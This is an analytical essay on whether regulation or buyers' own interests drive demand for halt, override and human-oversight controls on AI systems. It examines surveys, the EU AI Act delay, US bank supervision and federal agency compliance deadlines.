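Reputation probably matters most when customers can leave. A bank whose AI agent pays invoices twice may lose customers. People who depend on unemployment benefits can't take their claims to another agency, so a benefits office has less to fear from disappointing them.

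Some buyers would prefer less human oversight than the rules encourage. Rudolf Rojas, an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because staff and contract cuts had left his department without the resources. He wanted AI agents to do the work and then report back (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). At the same event, a Customs and Border Protection official favoured keeping people in the loop.

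Rojas still wanted controls, as well as more regulation of AI. He would give agents "minimal privileges, minimal role", monitor them continuously and let them run without a person only inside a well-protected network. For a department short of staff, restricting an agent's permissions makes economic sense because it takes work mainly at the start, whereas human review takes time in every case. Without rules, buyers might choose more automatic limits and fewer human reviewers than rule-makers would like. That choice would suit a system that sorts crop photographs better than one that can refuse loans to farmers.

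### What surveys can prove

Few surveys measure whether buyers want control over AI because of a legal duty or for their own reasons. In Ethisphere's survey, only 2% of respondents named regulatory uncertainty as the obstacle to responsible AI adoption. The most common answers were inaccurate output and the exposure of confidential data. Ethisphere infers that compliance teams are not waiting for EU regulators. However, the question was about obstacles to using AI, and a company that is certain about a law can still buy a control only because that law requires it.

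Moody's *The evolving model risk management landscape in banking* describes a survey of 79 leaders in model risk management, who saw their function moving from compliance to a "strategic capability". They may well be right, but they also have an incentive to say so, because a department that helps the business can ask for a larger budget than one that only satisfies examiners.

A manager's stated reason for wanting controllable AI shows which concerns she recognises and is willing to report, but not what she would do if the law were repealed. She might cite the law because that is the quickest way to get money for a control she already wanted, or cite safety because a regulation put it on her checklist.

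An experiment would provide better evidence. Researchers could offer purchasing managers two products that differ only in price and in whether the buyer can stop them, and tell half the managers that the law requires buyers to have that ability. If the managers who were told this would pay $40,000 extra for the product they can stop, and the rest would pay $25,000 extra, the legal duty would account for $15,000 of the demand and the buyers' own interests for $25,000. Nobody appears to have published such a study.

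### When rules copy existing practice

Careful buyers and suppliers may adopt a control before legislators require it, so finding the control wherever the rule applies does not prove that the rule caused its adoption.

A dispute during the drafting of the AI Act bears on how much demand regulation creates. The Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, a set of procedures for keeping a product up to standard. Ben Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, included the cost of this system in his estimate of what the Act would cost businesses. Commission staff had left it out because they believed most companies making AI already had one, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). If the staff were right, the requirement mostly formalized what companies already did, though the staff had an interest in keeping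 the estimate low.

US bank supervisors seem to have followed industry practice in a different way. When they excluded generative and agentic AI from their 2026 guidance, a growing number of banks were already recording AI systems in inventories separate from their other models, according to ProSight, an association for financial risk professionals. In share trading, an industry body recommended a kill button almost eight years before the EU required one.

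The law can also influence buyers who seem to have acted before it. Ethisphere's respondents considered investigation findings, disciplinary recommendations and employee monitoring among the riskiest uses of AI in their work. The AI Act's high-risk list also covers making decisions about workers and monitoring them. Ethisphere treats the match as a sign of good judgement, because the respondents answered before the July 2026 amendment took effect or just as it did. But the list had been law since 2024 and their job is to know such laws, so they may have learned from the Act which uses to worry about.

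A rule that copies good practice can still change the behaviour of less careful buyers. If 70 of 100 firms already have a halt control and a new law raises the number to 95, the law accounts for 25 of those controls. A researcher who looks only at the final number may wrongly credit the law with all 95.

### Three changes as tests

Comparing buyers before and after a rule changes is more informative than comparing regulated and unregulated firms at one point in time. Three rule changes in 2026 allow this test, and the results should differ depending on which of the two explanations is right.

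| Change | If regulation drives demand | If buyers' own interests drive it |
|---|---|---|
| The EU postpones its high-risk duties to December 2027 or later | Buyers drop or delay requests for override and stop controls | Requests continue |
| US bank guidance excludes generative and agentic AI from April 2026 | Banks ask for less control over excluded systems than over equally risky covered ones | Requests depend on what a failure would cost |
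| US federal agencies must comply or stop by 3 April 2026 | Agencies add controls or withdraw systems around the deadline | Little changes, because agencies already control their riskiest systems |

Before the delay became law, *What the EU AI Act delay means for the industry* (Bertuzzi, January 2026) reported that the proposal was already slowing companies' investment in compliance and unsettling people who had recently started careers in AI governance. This suggests that the deadline was driving some of the spending.

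The original deadline had prompted little action from most companies, though. On 1 April 2026, four months before the duties were due to begin, Vision Compliance (2026) reported that 78% of the organisations it had assessed had taken no meaningful steps to comply. The firm sells compliance advice, so it benefits from alarming figures, and its clients may not be typical. Some may also have waited because they expected the delay.

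According to IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, many organisations kept investing in staff training on AI even though legislators might soften the duty to provide it, because they considered training part of running AI well. This suggests that organisations act for their own reasons rather than because of regulation, but only for a fairly inexpensive activity with obvious benefits. None of these accounts covers whether buyers asked for fewer override or halt controls, so the delay is better evidence about compliance budgets than about what buyers require of products.

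Banks had begun to exclude some AI systems from the guidance before the official exclusion did, so comparing the excluded systems with those still covered is a less clean test than it might seem. Under the 2011 guidance, most banks avoided validating Microsoft's Copilot and other generative AI by classing them as productivity tools instead of models, according to *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?*, from the trade publication Risk.net. Banks usually skipped this costly check when a different label let them, which suggests that supervision had been responsible for much of the checking.

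The inference is weaker for tools that do little harm. An employee who uses Copilot to summarise a meeting can read the summary before acting on it, so a bank might reasonably decide that full validation is not worth the cost. The evidence would be stronger if banks had also skipped the checks for an agent that approves loans.

Supervisors also soon returned to the excluded systems, and by June 2026 their examiners were asking banks about kill switches. A bank that asked a supplier for a halt control in August might have been worried about its own losses or about its next examination. No one has published figures on what banks required from suppliers before and after April.

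The federal deadline added pressure on agencies. An earlier version of the duty had let them ask for more time, and *Critical Analysis of 2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (ICTworks, 2026) reports that 206 uses in the 2024 inventory had extensions of up to a year. ICTworks calculates that this was 91% of the uses that had to comply, though it would be 59% of Brookings' larger total of 351 rights- or safety-impacting uses. By either count, most of these uses did not already have all the required safeguards, which is evidence against the idea that agencies would have adopted them unprompted.

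By April 2026, agencies no longer had the general option to extend. FedScoop found that a few agencies then withdrew uses or completed their entries, while others relabelled uses or missed the deadline. In mid-April, Brookings reported that more than 85% of the government's deployed high-impact uses still lacked some required information, although its data may not include the latest updates.

Of the AI uses that Brookings could match across the 2024 and 2025 inventories, 175 kept their risky status under the new rules, 32 lost it and eight gained it. The 32 included nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. In more than half of the 32, agencies argued that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. The change in definition probably explains some of these shifts, so not every lost label is an evasion.

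The deadline clearly changed agencies' behaviour, as the regulatory explanation predicts, but mostly in how they recorded and labelled their systems. The decision rule helps explain why. M-25-21 sets no penalties, so an agency that ignores it has little to lose, and relabelling a system costs far less than rebuilding it. FedScoop does not report any agency asking a supplier for a new halt control to meet the deadline.

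### Where regulation matters most

The evidence supports different answers for different buyers and kinds of stopping. The judgements in the table are provisional because almost nobody has recorded what buyers asked for before and after a rule changed.

| Buyer | Kind of stopping | Probable main source of demand |
|---|---|---|
| EU trading firms | Halting | Regulation, which made an industry idea compulsory |
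| Banks | Restricting credit and other predictive models | Supervision |
| Banks | Halting agents that move money | The bank's own losses, reinforced by examiners |
| US federal agencies | Discontinuing or suspending use | Regulation, with weak enforcement |
| EU employers and public bodies | Overriding decisions about people | Regulation, mostly as the 2027 deadline approaches |
| Companies outside regulated sectors | Blocking or halting agents | Security and the company's own losses |

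Regulation is probably not the main source of demand for controllable AI across the whole market. The rules cover too little of what organisations buy, and most of them don't require a way to stop the system. Suppliers such as Microsoft and ServiceNow also sell stop controls to customers who aren't required to have them, although that doesn't prove why the suppliers first built them.

The claim that regulation is the main source of demand is much stronger for controls that protect people other than the buyer. A company has its own reasons to halt an agent that is wasting its money. It has less reason to pay for a way to reverse a wrongful rejection, because the rejected person bears most of the harm and may never learn that AI was involved. If regulators dropped their oversight rules, buyers would probably keep asking for ways to halt agents but ask less often for ways to override decisions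 about applicants and claimants.

Tenders published around the December 2027 deadline could test whether regulation is driving demand for override controls. Researchers could compare European tenders for recruitment tools, which the AI Act will cover, with those for coding agents, which it generally will not. If requests for override controls rise sharply for recruitment tools but barely change for coding agents, the law is the likely cause. If they rise equally for both, buyers are probably responding to something else, such as a well-publicised accident. Researchers should start collecting tenders well before the deadline, because buyers who expect to use a tool for five years may already be asking for the controls.
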